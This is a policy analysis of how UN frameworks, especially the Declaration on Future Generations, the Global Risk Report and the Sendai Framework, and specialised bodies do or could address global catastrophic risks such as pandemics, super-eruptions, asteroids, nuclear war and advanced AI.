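The Declaration on Future Generations was the first intergovernmental agreement to recognise the interests of people not yet born, but it is much less definite about who should look after those interests. In paragraph 32(a), United Nations member states only "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint an envoy, which in diplomatic language means they neither approve nor reject it.

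A few weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks" (Tilbury, *Future Generations in Global Governance*, 2026). In March 2025 Guterres still planned to make it later that year, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). Tilbury reports, however, that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post that June. The UN finished the terms of reference in July and now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and ongoing reforms.

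*A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by SOIF, a foresight organisation that campaigns for the post, suggests that philanthropists could fund it. That would address the funding problem, but the UN says the appointment also awaits further decisions by member states.

Less visible parts of the agenda have continued. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the talks on the Declaration, have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations to keep other governments interested. The UN is setting up a network of contact points across its agencies to promote long-term thinking. The deadline for setting it up was 30 June 2026, and the UN's *Paragraph 31* tracker page lists the work as still in progress. On 14 July 2026 the president of the General Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the Pact. The Assembly will formally review the Declaration in 2028, at a high-level meeting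 at the start of its eighty-third session.

Tilbury contrasts this with the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026, with a responsible commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028. The comparison shows that an institution can act on the idea. But the strategy, as Tilbury describes it, covers foresight in policymaking, education, jobs, housing, healthcare, inherited wealth and regions in decline. The Dutch "Generation Test", which SOIF's *One year in practice* presents as another success, also checks whether policies are fair between generations. These are reasonable ways to interpret a duty to the future, but a government could carry them all out without preparing for any catastrophe.

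### What the Global Risk Report measures

The risk report is the one proposal that Guterres has carried out in full, probably because it needed no new powers. The United Nations (2024) said on its survey form that it planned to publish the results before the summit, but the first edition came out only in mid-2025, so governments negotiated the Pact without it. IEF's *UN Global Risk Report* (2025) announced the publication on 3 July.

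For that edition, the United Nations (2024) ran an online survey between February and May 2024. It kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because they were incomplete. The respondents came from 136 countries, though 46% were from Europe and North America. Only 83 answered on behalf of member states. The others were risk experts and academics, people from civil society and business, and UN staff.

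Respondents rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity by 2050, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Inaction on climate change ranked first, followed by large-scale pollution, misinformation and disinformation, and natural hazards. A new pandemic was 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th. Events from space, such as asteroid impacts and solar storms, came last.

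A score of this kind suits problems already under way. It lowers the ranking of any risk that respondents consider unlikely, however severe, so it is a poor way to find the "catastrophic and existential risks" that Guterres wanted the UN to identify. The survey also set a fairly low bar, defining a global risk as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". The UN noted that this was a working definition for the report, not an official one. UNDRR's briefing note on hazards with escalation potential remains closer to what *Our Common Agenda* asked for.

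Respondents also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions could identify a risk, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. Each respondent rated five of the 28 risks, chosen at random. Events from space scored lowest, at 3.6, followed by a breakdown in cybersecurity and the spread of non-state armed and criminal groups, both at 3.9. AI scored 4.1, a new pandemic 4.2 and natural hazards 4.4. Climate change scored highest, at only 4.8. Each score rests on about 200 answers at most, so a gap of a tenth of a point means very little.

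The averages across all the risks are more informative. Respondents gave institutions 4.7 for identifying risks, and 4.1 for both reducing them and limiting the damage. The obstacles they chose most often were weak governance or coordination (1,568 mentions) and a lack of political consensus (1,388), while inadequate data and information got 823. These answers support the part of the second view about convening more than the part about foresight, since respondents thought the UN was better at identifying risks than at acting on them.

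The second edition appeared on 15 September 2026. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries, and inaction on climate change again ranked as the most important risk. Concern about AI rose sharply. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), AI and frontier technologies now rank fifth from the bottom of the 28 risks for preparedness, compared with eighth from the bottom in the first edition.

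War rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expect each risk, the largest rise of any risk. Thirty-six per cent expect a large-scale war with worldwide effects within a year. The UN News story that allAfrica (2026) republished describes war as respondents' top fear, which is true of its urgency but not of its overall importance. 吳 (2026), in *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險*, adds that war is the only risk in the top six on all four main measures: importance, imminence, links to other risks and lack of preparedness. War is also the only large risk that the UN's definition of a hazard excludes.

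Biorisks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance than any other risk in the survey, and the UN comments that attention has shifted six years after COVID-19. There is no obvious reason why the chance of a severe pandemic would have dropped between 2024 and 2026, and advances in biotechnology and AI suggest it rose. The survey reflects people's current worries, which for rare events depend heavily on how long ago the last one happened. This is some reason to fix commitments on rare catastrophes in a fifteen-year agreement, because a list of priorities based on the survey would already have downgraded pandemics.

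### What these texts ask of the disaster framework

The texts contain very little about disaster risk reduction. In the 2023 policy brief, Guterres mentioned the Sendai Framework once, alongside the development goals and the Paris climate agreement, and argued that nothing would protect vulnerable people from global shocks better than implementing such agreements faster. This gives the disaster framework the clear role of reducing risk beforehand, while the platform would organise the response. The division makes sense and answers one criticism in Hoffman's memo, that a platform manages the consequences of a shock without addressing its causes.

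The adopted texts are vaguer. UNDRR's *Reducing disaster risks to deliver a resilient future* identifies the relevant passages. In paragraph 18 of the Declaration, governments pledge to "implement measures to reduce disaster risk and build resilience", in a sentence that is otherwise about the environment. In Action 6 of the Pact, they agree to promote "a disaster risk-informed approach to sustainable development". Neither passage mentions catastrophes or global shocks, or calls for any change to Sendai or its successor.

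UNDRR interprets its role more broadly. It thinks the Declaration requires work on "new, emerging and future risks", and that it is well placed to coordinate disaster risk management across the UN. But its examples are mostly early warning, climate adaptation, resilient infrastructure and finance for vulnerable countries, and it does not discuss complex global shocks.

### Can a disaster agency act on a duty to the future?

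A disaster agency could comply with paragraph 18 by carrying on as before. A flood wall, a cyclone shelter and a pandemic plan all reduce disaster risk, and the Declaration gives no reason to choose one over another. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think human extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but allows a recovery. This is a value judgement, though, and an agency would still have to work out which measures help. The interests of people alive today already justify most proposed measures, such as food reserves and tested plans.

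A longer time horizon is the most promising way to put the duty into practice. Governments could agree that national risk assessments should look ahead fifty years, roughly the lifetime of a bridge or a power station, instead of the agreement's fifteen. At the rate Stauffer and colleagues give for eruptions of magnitude 7 or greater, the chance of at least one rises from just under 3% over fifteen years to about 9% over fifty. Many planners would ignore the lower figure but find the higher one harder to leave out of a risk assessment. Disaster agencies already make this sort of calculation for floods and earthquakes, so they would need no new expertise.

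This works for hazards with a roughly stable rate. It would do little for engineered pathogens or AI, because nobody can say what either technology will be like in fifty years, and a longer horizon makes the estimate worse. For those hazards, the shocks agenda offers more than the future-generations agenda. In its original passage on the platform, which Hoffman reprints, *Our Common Agenda* suggested contact points, protocols for working with existing emergency arrangements, and regular exercises to find gaps. A successor framework could ask each country to name an office that other governments can reach in a global shock, and to take part in an international exercise every few years. Disaster agencies already run exercises regularly, and this one would not depend on what caused the shock.

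These national arrangements were supposed to connect to a wider UN system for global shocks. In 2023 a government could reasonably argue that the disaster framework should stay as it was, because the UN was about to build that system. In late 2026 the system consists of a survey, a task team, a short paper and an unfinished network of contact points. The argument that a disaster agreement should be only one part of a wider system is still sound, but it is no longer a good reason to leave catastrophic risk out of the agreement.

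Supporters of the second view could answer that the governments that removed the platform from the Pact will also negotiate Sendai's successor, and may be no more receptive then. They may be right, but those governments objected mainly to giving the Secretary-General more authority and to duplicating the work of UN agencies. A commitment by each state to assess and rehearse for a global shock on its own territory would do neither.

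The 2028 review of the Declaration could help link the two processes, since it will probably fall about a year into the talks on the next disaster framework. The Secretary-General has to prepare a report for the review and could use it to specify what a disaster agreement should contribute to preparing for global shocks. Guterres's successor will hold the office by then and may not share his priorities.

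## The case for keeping the framework on vulnerability and everyday disasters

Supporters of a catastrophe clause or a global platform start from a very large event and work back to what governments should prepare. Many disaster scholars start instead with the people harmed by ordinary floods, storms and earthquakes, and ask which decisions put them in danger. They think the next framework should focus on changing those decisions and on giving local governments the money and authority to act, and should turn to extreme scenarios later, if at all.

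### How development creates risk

Ben Wisner, a leading scholar of this school, co-wrote an article in *Nature* in 1976 on taking the "natural" out of "natural disaster". A flood may be natural, but whether it becomes a disaster depends on what people did beforehand, often for ordinary commercial or political reasons. A city might let developers build on a flood plain because the land is cheap. Poorer families move in because they cannot afford to live elsewhere. When the area floods, the families and the government pay for the damage, while the developers keep their profit. These scholars call the city's decision "risk creation" and the poverty, land prices and political weakness behind it "root causes".

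Government policies meant to protect people can also create risk. *Multi-hazard risk assessment and management* (Tiggeloven, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that flood insurance can encourage more people to live on flood plains.

In *Five Years Beyond Sendai*, Wisner (2020) assessed the Sendai Framework's first five years using a dozen questions that he and a colleague had earlier asked about the Hyogo Framework. He found that the targets were more specific, governments' progress was easier to monitor, and women and civil society were more visible. But he concluded that neither agreement dealt with the root causes of disaster. He wanted UNDRR to take a much bolder role and, together with civil society, warn everyone working on the UN's development agenda when their projects might create new risk, especially for poor and marginalised people. That would be difficult for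 UNDRR because it serves the member states, and some of those projects would be theirs.

*The peace imperative for the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a later analysis of the Sendai text, supports part of this criticism. The text never mentions peace and, according to the paper, avoids the social and political dynamics behind disaster risk.

### What Sendai has and has not changed

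Progress on the targets fits this diagnosis fairly well. *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft from the Integrated Research on Disaster Risk programme, an international network of scientists, reports the most improvement in deaths, national and local strategies, and early warning. It reports limited or no progress on the number of people affected, economic losses, damage to infrastructure and international support. Warning systems can save lives without changing where or how a society builds, but losses and damage depend on both.

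The targets on people affected and economic losses are relative to population and GDP, so population and economic growth alone don't explain the poor results. Tiggeloven and colleagues also report a lack of progress on preventing new risk and say that disaster impacts keep rising in absolute terms even though countries are investing more in reducing them. This pattern suggests that governments have mostly carried out the parts of Sendai that don't affect development choices. It doesn't prove that those choices are the main cause, because climate change is also raising losses.

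Everyday disasters also harm a very large number of people. According to *Alternative Futures for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025), a UN Development Programme paper from its dialogue with Switzerland, disasters affected about 167 million people in 2024 and caused over $240 billion in economic losses. At that rate, the number of people affected over a fifteen-year agreement would reach about 2.5 billion, with many people counted more than once.

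The earlier comparison of expected deaths left out how well governments can reduce each risk, and disaster scholars have figures on this that support their case. Participants in the dialogue put the usual return on reducing disaster risk at between $4 and $15 or more for each dollar spent. Any such figure for a global catastrophe would depend heavily on a guess about how likely the catastrophe is. The range for ordinary disasters is also uncertain, because the participants describe cost-benefit analysis of risk reduction as the exception, and the estimates may come mainly from projects that already looked worthwhile.

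Maskrey, Jain and Lavell (2023), in *The social construction of systemic risk*, see better management of conventional risk as the way to eventually manage larger, connected risks. A town that cannot clear its drains or pay a rescue service is unlikely to carry out a plan for a volcanic winter. Much of what it would need for that plan, such as a reliable budget and trusted officials, would also help with floods.

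*Looking back and beyond Sendai* (2015), published less than three weeks before the Sendai conference, makes a stricter version of the case. It argues that institutions should concentrate on natural hazards, and on vulnerability because it is the only component of risk that people can change. Governments rejected the focus on natural hazards at Sendai, where they extended the framework to biological and technological hazards. The claim that people can change only vulnerability is true of earthquakes, but not of hazards that people create.

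### What practitioners want after 2030

Four recent documents give a fair idea of what organisations in the field want for Sendai's remaining years and afterwards. None mentions existential or global catastrophic risk.

The UNDP paper covers the period after 2030 in the most detail. The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 May 2025, with people from at least fifteen organisations, including the Red Cross federation, the UN's refugee and migration agencies, and UNDRR itself. Participants agreed on eight messages, beginning with a call to continue Sendai's principles and simplify the guidance. They complained that local officials struggle to put each new concept into practice, such as "anticipatory action", "systemic risk" and "adaptive governance". They wanted more money to go directly to local actors, and some way to hold people accountable for creating risk. They saw political and economic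 interests as the main obstacle, rather than a lack of solutions.

The participants thought that even ten or fifteen years might be too short for work that can take decades. They argued for keeping Sendai's goals and targets, because replacing goals and targets shifts accountability. Such an agreement would leave global catastrophe within the framework's scope but not covered by its targets, as it is now. They left open the larger question of whether disaster risk reduction should remain a separate framework or become part of a single agreement on sustainable development. If governments chose a single agreement, supporters of a catastrophe clause would have to find another place for it.

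The word "catastrophic" occurs only once in the paper, where the participants criticise "catastrophic visions of the future" for disempowering people, particularly communities and the young. They wanted communication based on solutions and success stories instead. They give no evidence for this, although it is plausible for public campaigns. It is less useful as advice to planners, who have to consider the worst cases. The participants themselves wanted to bring several emerging risks under Sendai, including ecosystem collapse, "biorisks" and new infectious diseases with previously unknown effects, but they did not mention AI.

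IRDR wrote its draft partly to help shape the next framework. The draft sets out nine areas of work, including technology and data, inequality, finance, local resilience and monitoring. Its five urgent actions include turning research models into tools for local planners, building early warning systems for several hazards, and appointing scientific advisers. IRDR also supports research on "emerging risks, and extreme hazards", which could include a global catastrophe, but it gives no example of one. It treats AI only as a tool for prediction and analysis.

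Gill (2026), in *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework*, asks whether scientists have a working route into the UN process. More than 3,600 people attended the 2025 Global Platform, the UN's main forum for reviewing Sendai, and about 10% identified themselves as part of a science and technology group. Yet Gill saw no sign of UNDRR's global scientific advisory group, whose online membership list dated from 2017–2018. The coordinators of the UN's official group for scientists gave no statement. Civil society was much better organised, and the co-chairs adopted key messages from its global network in their summary of the event. Gill relies partly on websites and acknowledges that they may not capture everything these groups do.

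Gill makes seven recommendations, such as named contact points in scientific unions and a regular science forum that feeds into the Global Platform. None concerns catastrophic risk, but the problem they address makes that risk harder to raise. Existential-risk researchers are mostly academics, so their natural route into the process is one of the weakest, while groups that favour local action have a good one. This may partly explain why catastrophic risk is missing from the other documents.

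UNDRR's own plans are similar. The four areas of focus in the public summary of its *Strategic Framework 2026-2030* are risk knowledge, locally led disaster risk reduction, financing, and readiness for recovery. UNDRR promises to help its partners deal with "the full spectrum of hazards" and to build an AI-enabled system for sharing risk information. The summary does not mention global catastrophes, or AI as a source of risk, although UNDRR had published a study of both for the 2023 midterm review.

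These omissions reflect low priority more than deliberate rejection. UNDRR's plan covers only the years to 2030, and Gill and IRDR wrote mainly about carrying out the present agreement, so they had little reason to discuss the scope of the next one. Still, UNDRR had helped write the briefing note on hazards that could escalate, which came out more than a year before the earliest of these documents. The note seems to have had little effect on what people in the field, or even UNDRR, plan to do next.

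### Where systemic-risk scholars differ

Scholars of systemic risk accept much of the argument about vulnerability, but they would widen the framework to cover failures that spread. Tiggeloven and colleagues reported on a June 2024 conference in Amsterdam where about 280 scientists and practitioners discussed how hazards interact. When surveyed before the conference, respondents most often cited the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which caused a tsunami and then the Fukushima nuclear disaster, as an example of such an interaction, according to the published *Author's Reply* to the paper's referees.

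A broader version of the idea appears in *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024), by the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), a network of experts from many fields. ASRA believes the world faces a "polycrisis" in which climate change, inequality, conflict and political instability overlap and often worsen one another, and it traces these problems to rapid industrial and technological growth since the Second World War. It lists AI and nuclear conflict among the dangers, but in its summary it describes the stakes as irreversible harm to people, societies and ecosystems, and does not mention human extinction.

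Root-cause and systemic-risk scholars would study the Fukushima disaster differently. A root-cause scholar would ask who decided to build a nuclear plant on that coast, who benefited, and how much say the people living nearby had. A systemic-risk scholar would trace how the damage spread from the sea defences to the reactors, the power supply and the wider economy, and look for places where someone could have stopped it. Both would find useful answers without estimating the chance of a global catastrophe.

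These groups would also want different things from Sendai's successor. Root-cause scholars want to change who holds money and power, and judge a framework by whether it stops governments and companies from creating risk. Tiggeloven and colleagues also want to address inequality, but put more weight on shared data standards, better models of how failures spread, and coordination between ministries and levels of government. ASRA also wants leaders to have an explicit mandate to assess systemic risk. These proposals need new concepts and tools, but participants in the UNDP dialogue wanted fewer of them.

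One referee of the paper by Tiggeloven and colleagues suspected that data scientists and modellers were recommending more data and modelling, and knew of many effective projects that had used very little data and no models. Tiggeloven and colleagues rejected the charge of a narrow disciplinary bias, but they added a discussion of when simpler community methods work better. They also acknowledged that existing institutions resist giving up power. They say most current approaches to systemic risk remain conceptual or deal with only one system. That would make it hard to write a firm commitment on systemic risk into an agreement.

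Maskrey and colleagues take a position between the two schools. They accept that connected systems can fail together, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, but argue that societies create this kind of risk through their development choices, as they do other kinds. Their remedies include preventing new risk and managing connected risks in local infrastructure, supply chains and ecosystems. UNDP's *The social construction of systemic risk*, an earlier version of the paper, also proposes a shift from treating systemic risk as a "global" phenomenon to acting on it locally. Maskrey and colleagues think that countries will discuss systemic risk only if it matters to their own political agendas. Wisner and Ilan Kelman, another well-known critic of risk creation, commented on an early draft.

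Local action works well when an important connection runs through one place, such as a port or power station that a city council can strengthen. But the council has no influence over whether a grain exporter on another continent bans sales in a bad year, and in a global harvest failure that decision might matter more than anything the council did. On this point, the systemic-risk scholars have the better argument for widening the framework. A commitment on failures that spread between continents would cover many global catastrophes, and negotiators could agree to it without settling what counts as existential.

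### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of existential-risk research

Some of the sharpest criticism of existential-risk research has come from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) from the field's two best-known university centres, at Oxford and Cambridge. They consider the study of global catastrophes vital but think the dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, is unfit for the purpose.

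One of Cremer and Kemp's objections is to the approach's values. It combines transhumanism (the belief that it would be good for people to become something more than human), total utilitarianism (the more total well-being, the better) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future can outweigh everything else). Under Bostrom's original definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also point out that a few very rich donors provide much of the field's money.

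They also criticise researchers in the field for looking for "the one hazard to kill them all" and giving too little attention to the weaknesses that would turn an event into a catastrophe. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could do enormous damage if it hit infrastructure that much of the world depends on. They recommend asking how much an event would raise the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. They want the field to learn from disaster risk reduction, where researchers have long studied exposure and vulnerability as well as hazards.

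Cremer and Kemp worry most about remedies. Bostrom has discussed protecting civilisation from dangerous inventions by having everyone wear a device that records what they do, with officials watching for threats. Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction would give governments a perfect excuse for emergency powers. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for each disaster's severity and size. The study is suggestive at best, because governments may use more emergency powers when a disaster is already going badly in ways that measures of severity miss. Cremer and Kemp would prefer bans or moratoriums on dangerous technologies, and citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks to take.

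Existential-risk researchers have good replies to some of this. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that a person does not have to be a transhumanist or a longtermist to oppose extinction. The deaths of people alive today are reason enough. Ord's definition, which refers to humanity's long-term potential, also looks more neutral than Bostrom's, but Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to this potential without first deciding what it is. That is a fair point and a good reason for negotiators to define a catastrophe by deaths and lost essential services rather than by human potential.

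The complaint about hazards was probably fairer in 2021 than it is now. Sundaram and Mani describe a field that increasingly studies connected systems, and the briefing note for UNDRR also looked for what the hazards it listed have in common.

Cremer and Kemp also objected that researchers rank AI above climate change on much weaker evidence. Progress in AI since 2021 makes it harder to dismiss the danger as speculation about systems that nobody has built. We still have much less data on AI than on climate change, but that is true of any new technology, and a government that waited for a good record of AI disasters might wait too long.

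The criticism of remedies applies much more to Bostrom's surveillance proposal than to anything suggested for the disaster framework. Existential-risk researchers and their partners have asked UNDRR and governments for risk assessments, contingency plans and exercises, none of which requires emergency powers. A UN negotiation also includes nearly every government, which makes it more representative than a research centre, although many governments represent their own citizens badly. Cremer and Kemp's paper is therefore more useful for deciding how to write a provision on catastrophic risk than for arguing against including one.

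### Does reducing vulnerability help in a global catastrophe?

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas tried to bring the two fields together by arguing that vulnerability and exposure matter for existential risk too. In Cremer and Kemp's summary, they propose to study what harms humanity, why that hazard could do so much harm, and why humanity is in its way. Few researchers had taken this up by May 2021. Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of the paper that month, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers, although those are older.

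The idea works well for a very large volcanic eruption, because deaths from famine would depend partly on whether poor households could afford the remaining food. Root-cause scholars already study poverty and access to food on a smaller scale. If governments halved the share of people who would starve, they would halve the expected deaths from famine without changing the chance of an eruption. A framework focused on vulnerability could therefore prevent many of these deaths, as long as governments also considered how vulnerable people are to the loss of harvests abroad.

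Global catastrophic risk would need separate consideration, because measures against everyday disasters can make a global one worse. Cheap imported grain protects a country from its own droughts but leaves it short of food if exporters everywhere stop selling. ASRA argues more generally that the systems modern societies depend on have become more vulnerable as they have become more connected and efficient.

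The approach fails when people have to stop a hazard at its source. Suppose someone releases an engineered pathogen that spreads easily, resists existing vaccines and kills most of the people it infects. Better clinics and less crowded housing would save some lives, but preventing the release would save far more. An advanced AI system that escaped human control could be harder still to prepare for, because it might reach people anywhere and nobody knows which local preparations would help. Cremer and Kemp prefer moratoriums, which likewise act on the hazard. They cite a 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification as an example of successful restraint, and it seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon.

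Root-cause scholars could fit such cases into their theory. A laboratory that makes a pathogen more dangerous is creating risk, much as a city does when it lets people build on a flood plain. Wisner's proposal that UNDRR warn of new risk could in principle extend to laboratories and AI companies. But the remedies these scholars usually recommend, such as local budgets, land-use rules and community planning, would have little effect on what a laboratory or an AI company decides to develop.

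## The case for leaving catastrophic hazards to health, security and technology bodies

A disaster agency lacks the specialists and the legal power to inspect a laboratory, count warheads or test an AI model before its release. The people who hold the relevant information usually have no duty to share it. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that the bodies that already deal with disease, weapons and technology should be the ones to prevent a global catastrophe. They think a passage on it in a voluntary disaster agreement would add little.

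Governments have more often left catastrophic hazards to specialist bodies than argued for doing so. Sundaram and Mani find that international rules on catastrophic risk usually apply to one hazard or class of hazards, and that the scale of the possible disaster makes little difference to who is in charge. A small attack with a biological weapon and one that killed a tenth of humanity would both fall under the Biological Weapons Convention.

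### What specialised bodies can do

The clearest example is inspection, which some specialist bodies carry out, while the Sendai Framework relies on governments to report on themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also sends inspectors. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), written in 2019 and reprinted five years later, lists the OPCW as having around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year.

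Specialised bodies also work with binding law, whereas a disaster framework is voluntary. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks, and Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

Another argument is that governments that lose a dispute in one forum often try to reopen it in another. Countries are still arguing at the WHO about who gets vaccines in the next pandemic, and talks on Sendai's successor will probably begin while that argument continues. If the disaster text also covered access to vaccines, each side would look for wording there to use in the health talks, and both negotiations could slow down. Small delegations would have trouble following the two.

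The argument from law and inspection is weaker for some hazards, though. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Negotiations to add a system of checks failed in the early 2000s, and in 2019 the treaty's support unit had three staff. In December 2026 António Guterres told a working group on strengthening the treaty that it still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. No worldwide treaty restricts the development of advanced AI.

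It makes sense to leave chemical weapons and civil nuclear material to inspectors, but there are hardly any inspectors for engineered pathogens and AI. This shortage doesn't make UNDRR, the UN's disaster agency, the right substitute, because it has no inspectors either and governments would be unlikely to give it any. If biological weapons need verification, governments should add it to the treaty that bans them.

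### Who governs what

Rhodes and Kemp went through the main hazards and asked which institutions cover each one, how well, and what they leave out. Their results, with Sundaram and Mani's more recent review and the new UN bodies on AI, give roughly this picture:

| Hazard | Main bodies and agreements | What they mostly do | What they mostly leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | WHO, International Health Regulations | Surveillance, alerts, medical guidance | Food, schooling and other services during a long disruption |
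| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, Security Council | A legal ban, a procedure for complaints | Verification, most of the response |
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA, Security Council | Limits on the spread of weapons, inspection of civil sites | Famine, displacement, recovery |
| Asteroid impact | Two UN-backed expert networks | Detection, warning, plans for deflection | Preparation on the ground, recovery |
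| Very large eruptions | Volcano observatories and scientific associations | Monitoring, shared research | Nearly everything else |
| Advanced AI | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assessment and discussion | Binding limits, emergency response |

The last column contains the best reply to the fourth view, which is that the specialised bodies rely on a disaster system that has not planned for catastrophes. Rhodes and Kemp found that response and recovery after nuclear war, asteroid impacts and very large eruptions would depend on the world's general arrangements for disasters, and they doubted that these would be adequate. They also called the mandate of UNDRR and Sendai on catastrophic risk "questionable", because both concentrate on smaller natural hazards. That seems too harsh, since Sendai's scope has no upper limit on size, but in practice the agreement does concentrate on smaller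 hazards.

The case for leaving each hazard to its own institution is weakest for very large volcanic eruptions, which barely have one. Rhodes and Kemp put the rate of super-eruptions at about one in 17,000 years, compared with one in several hundred thousand for asteroid impacts of global consequence. Yet no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and countries do not share a standard set of alert levels. UNESCO's programme on geological hazards mentioned super-eruptions as a threat to humankind, but Rhodes and Kemp found no evidence that the programme had worked on them.

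Many institutions deal with climate change, but they all concentrate on likely outcomes. Rhodes and Kemp found no mechanism in the main climate agreements for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point or recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe.

Other gaps lie between institutions. None of the separate communities that study volcanoes, nuclear war and asteroids is responsible for feeding people if a loss of sunlight ruins harvests. *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bajema and Rezzonico, 2021) argues that existing institutions were not built to adapt to new risks in their own fields, let alone to risks that combine several. The foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) likewise warns against handling climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI in isolation.

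Dividing the work by task would answer most of these objections. Specialised bodies would keep prevention, inspection and technical warning. The disaster framework would cover what people need once prevention has failed, which is much the same for several hazards. The practical problem of connecting the two would remain, and asteroid researchers have probably made the most progress on it.

### How the asteroid network works

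In 2013 the UN's committee on outer space recommended a system for dealing with asteroids that might hit the Earth, which led to the creation of two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which had more than 71 signatories by 2025, finds and tracks dangerous objects. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together countries with space agencies to consider how to deflect an asteroid, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs runs its secretariat.

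The network has agreed to act when the chance of an impact exceeds 1%. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024, and its estimated chance of impact soon passed that level. According to Sundaram and Mani, the network met, began to share information with governments and organised more observations, which by April 2025 had ruled out an impact on Earth. This tested the warning system, but not what would follow a warning.

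Disaster agencies take part in this work. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and NASA have run five large tabletop exercises in which officials work through an imaginary asteroid impact. From these and similar exercises at international conferences, planners learned that countries needed to coordinate better. Asteroid specialists are now trying to set up a working group on disaster management. In 2019 the warning network was drafting a definition of near-Earth objects for UNDRR's list of hazards, and the current list includes them. The link is modest, but it shows that a technical body can supply knowledge to the disaster system without giving up authority.

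Asteroids are easier to deal with than other hazards, partly because astronomers can express the danger as a single probability and check one another's calculations. Also, nobody is to blame for an asteroid, and a country loses nothing by reporting one. Rhodes and Kemp add that disputes about fairness are much less of a problem for asteroids than for pandemics. Volcanology is more typical, since its global database on volcanic unrest lets researchers hold back new data for two years.

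A disaster framework could copy some of this for volcanoes. Governments could ask their observatories to agree on common alert levels and a threshold for warning distant countries. They could start with only the consent of the observatories and their governments, and the main association of observatories already connects 80 of them in 33 countries. Nine advisory centres also already warn airlines worldwide about volcanic ash. A similar system to warn ministries of agriculture about a possible loss of sunlight would not need a new treaty, though it would need a good deal of new science.

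### Health and the Bangkok Principles

Health has the most developed link with disaster risk reduction. A year after the Sendai conference, governments and experts met in Bangkok and agreed seven principles for carrying out the health parts of the framework. These Bangkok Principles are recommendations. They ask countries to:

- include health in disaster plans, and disasters in health plans;
- improve cooperation between health authorities and others, including on the International Health Regulations;
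- invest in reducing risk, for example by building safer hospitals;
- train health workers in disaster risk reduction;
- use data on deaths, illness and disability in warning systems and national risk assessments;
- share information and science across sectors and borders, for all hazards including biological ones;
- make laws, policies and institutions more consistent with one another.

The principles are sensible, and a country that had followed them would have been better prepared in 2020. But they set no deadline, provide no money and name no office responsible for the result. In 2019 the WHO published a fuller framework for managing health emergencies and disasters, which drew on the principles and was also voluntary.

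The International Health Regulations are legally binding. When health officials detect an unusual event, they assess whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO's Director-General, with advice from an expert committee, can then declare a public health emergency of international concern.

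A declaration allows the WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which countries may ignore. The regulations also require each country to build core capacities, such as laboratories, surveillance and plans for chemical and radiation emergencies, but evaluations by outside experts are voluntary and nobody enforces the results. Sundaram and Mani quote a review of the COVID-19 period which found that many countries had applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough, or had deliberately ignored them.

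Countries amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 except in countries that had rejected them, as the United States had. The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely or likely to, exceeds or could exceed the capacity of health systems, causes or could cause substantial social and economic disruption, and requires an international response involving the whole of government and society. The new level partly answers critics who had called the old system too "all or nothing". It also gives disaster agencies a clear opportunity to take part, because a health ministry cannot mobilise a whole government by itself.

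### What happened during COVID-19

Cooperation between disaster agencies and health ministries during the pandemic varied greatly between countries, and there is little international evidence on it. One indirect measure, from the midterm review, is the small share of countries that reported COVID-19 deaths through Sendai's monitoring system. Health ministries were collecting these figures every day, so in most countries either the data did not reach the disaster agencies or officials there did not think it was theirs to report.

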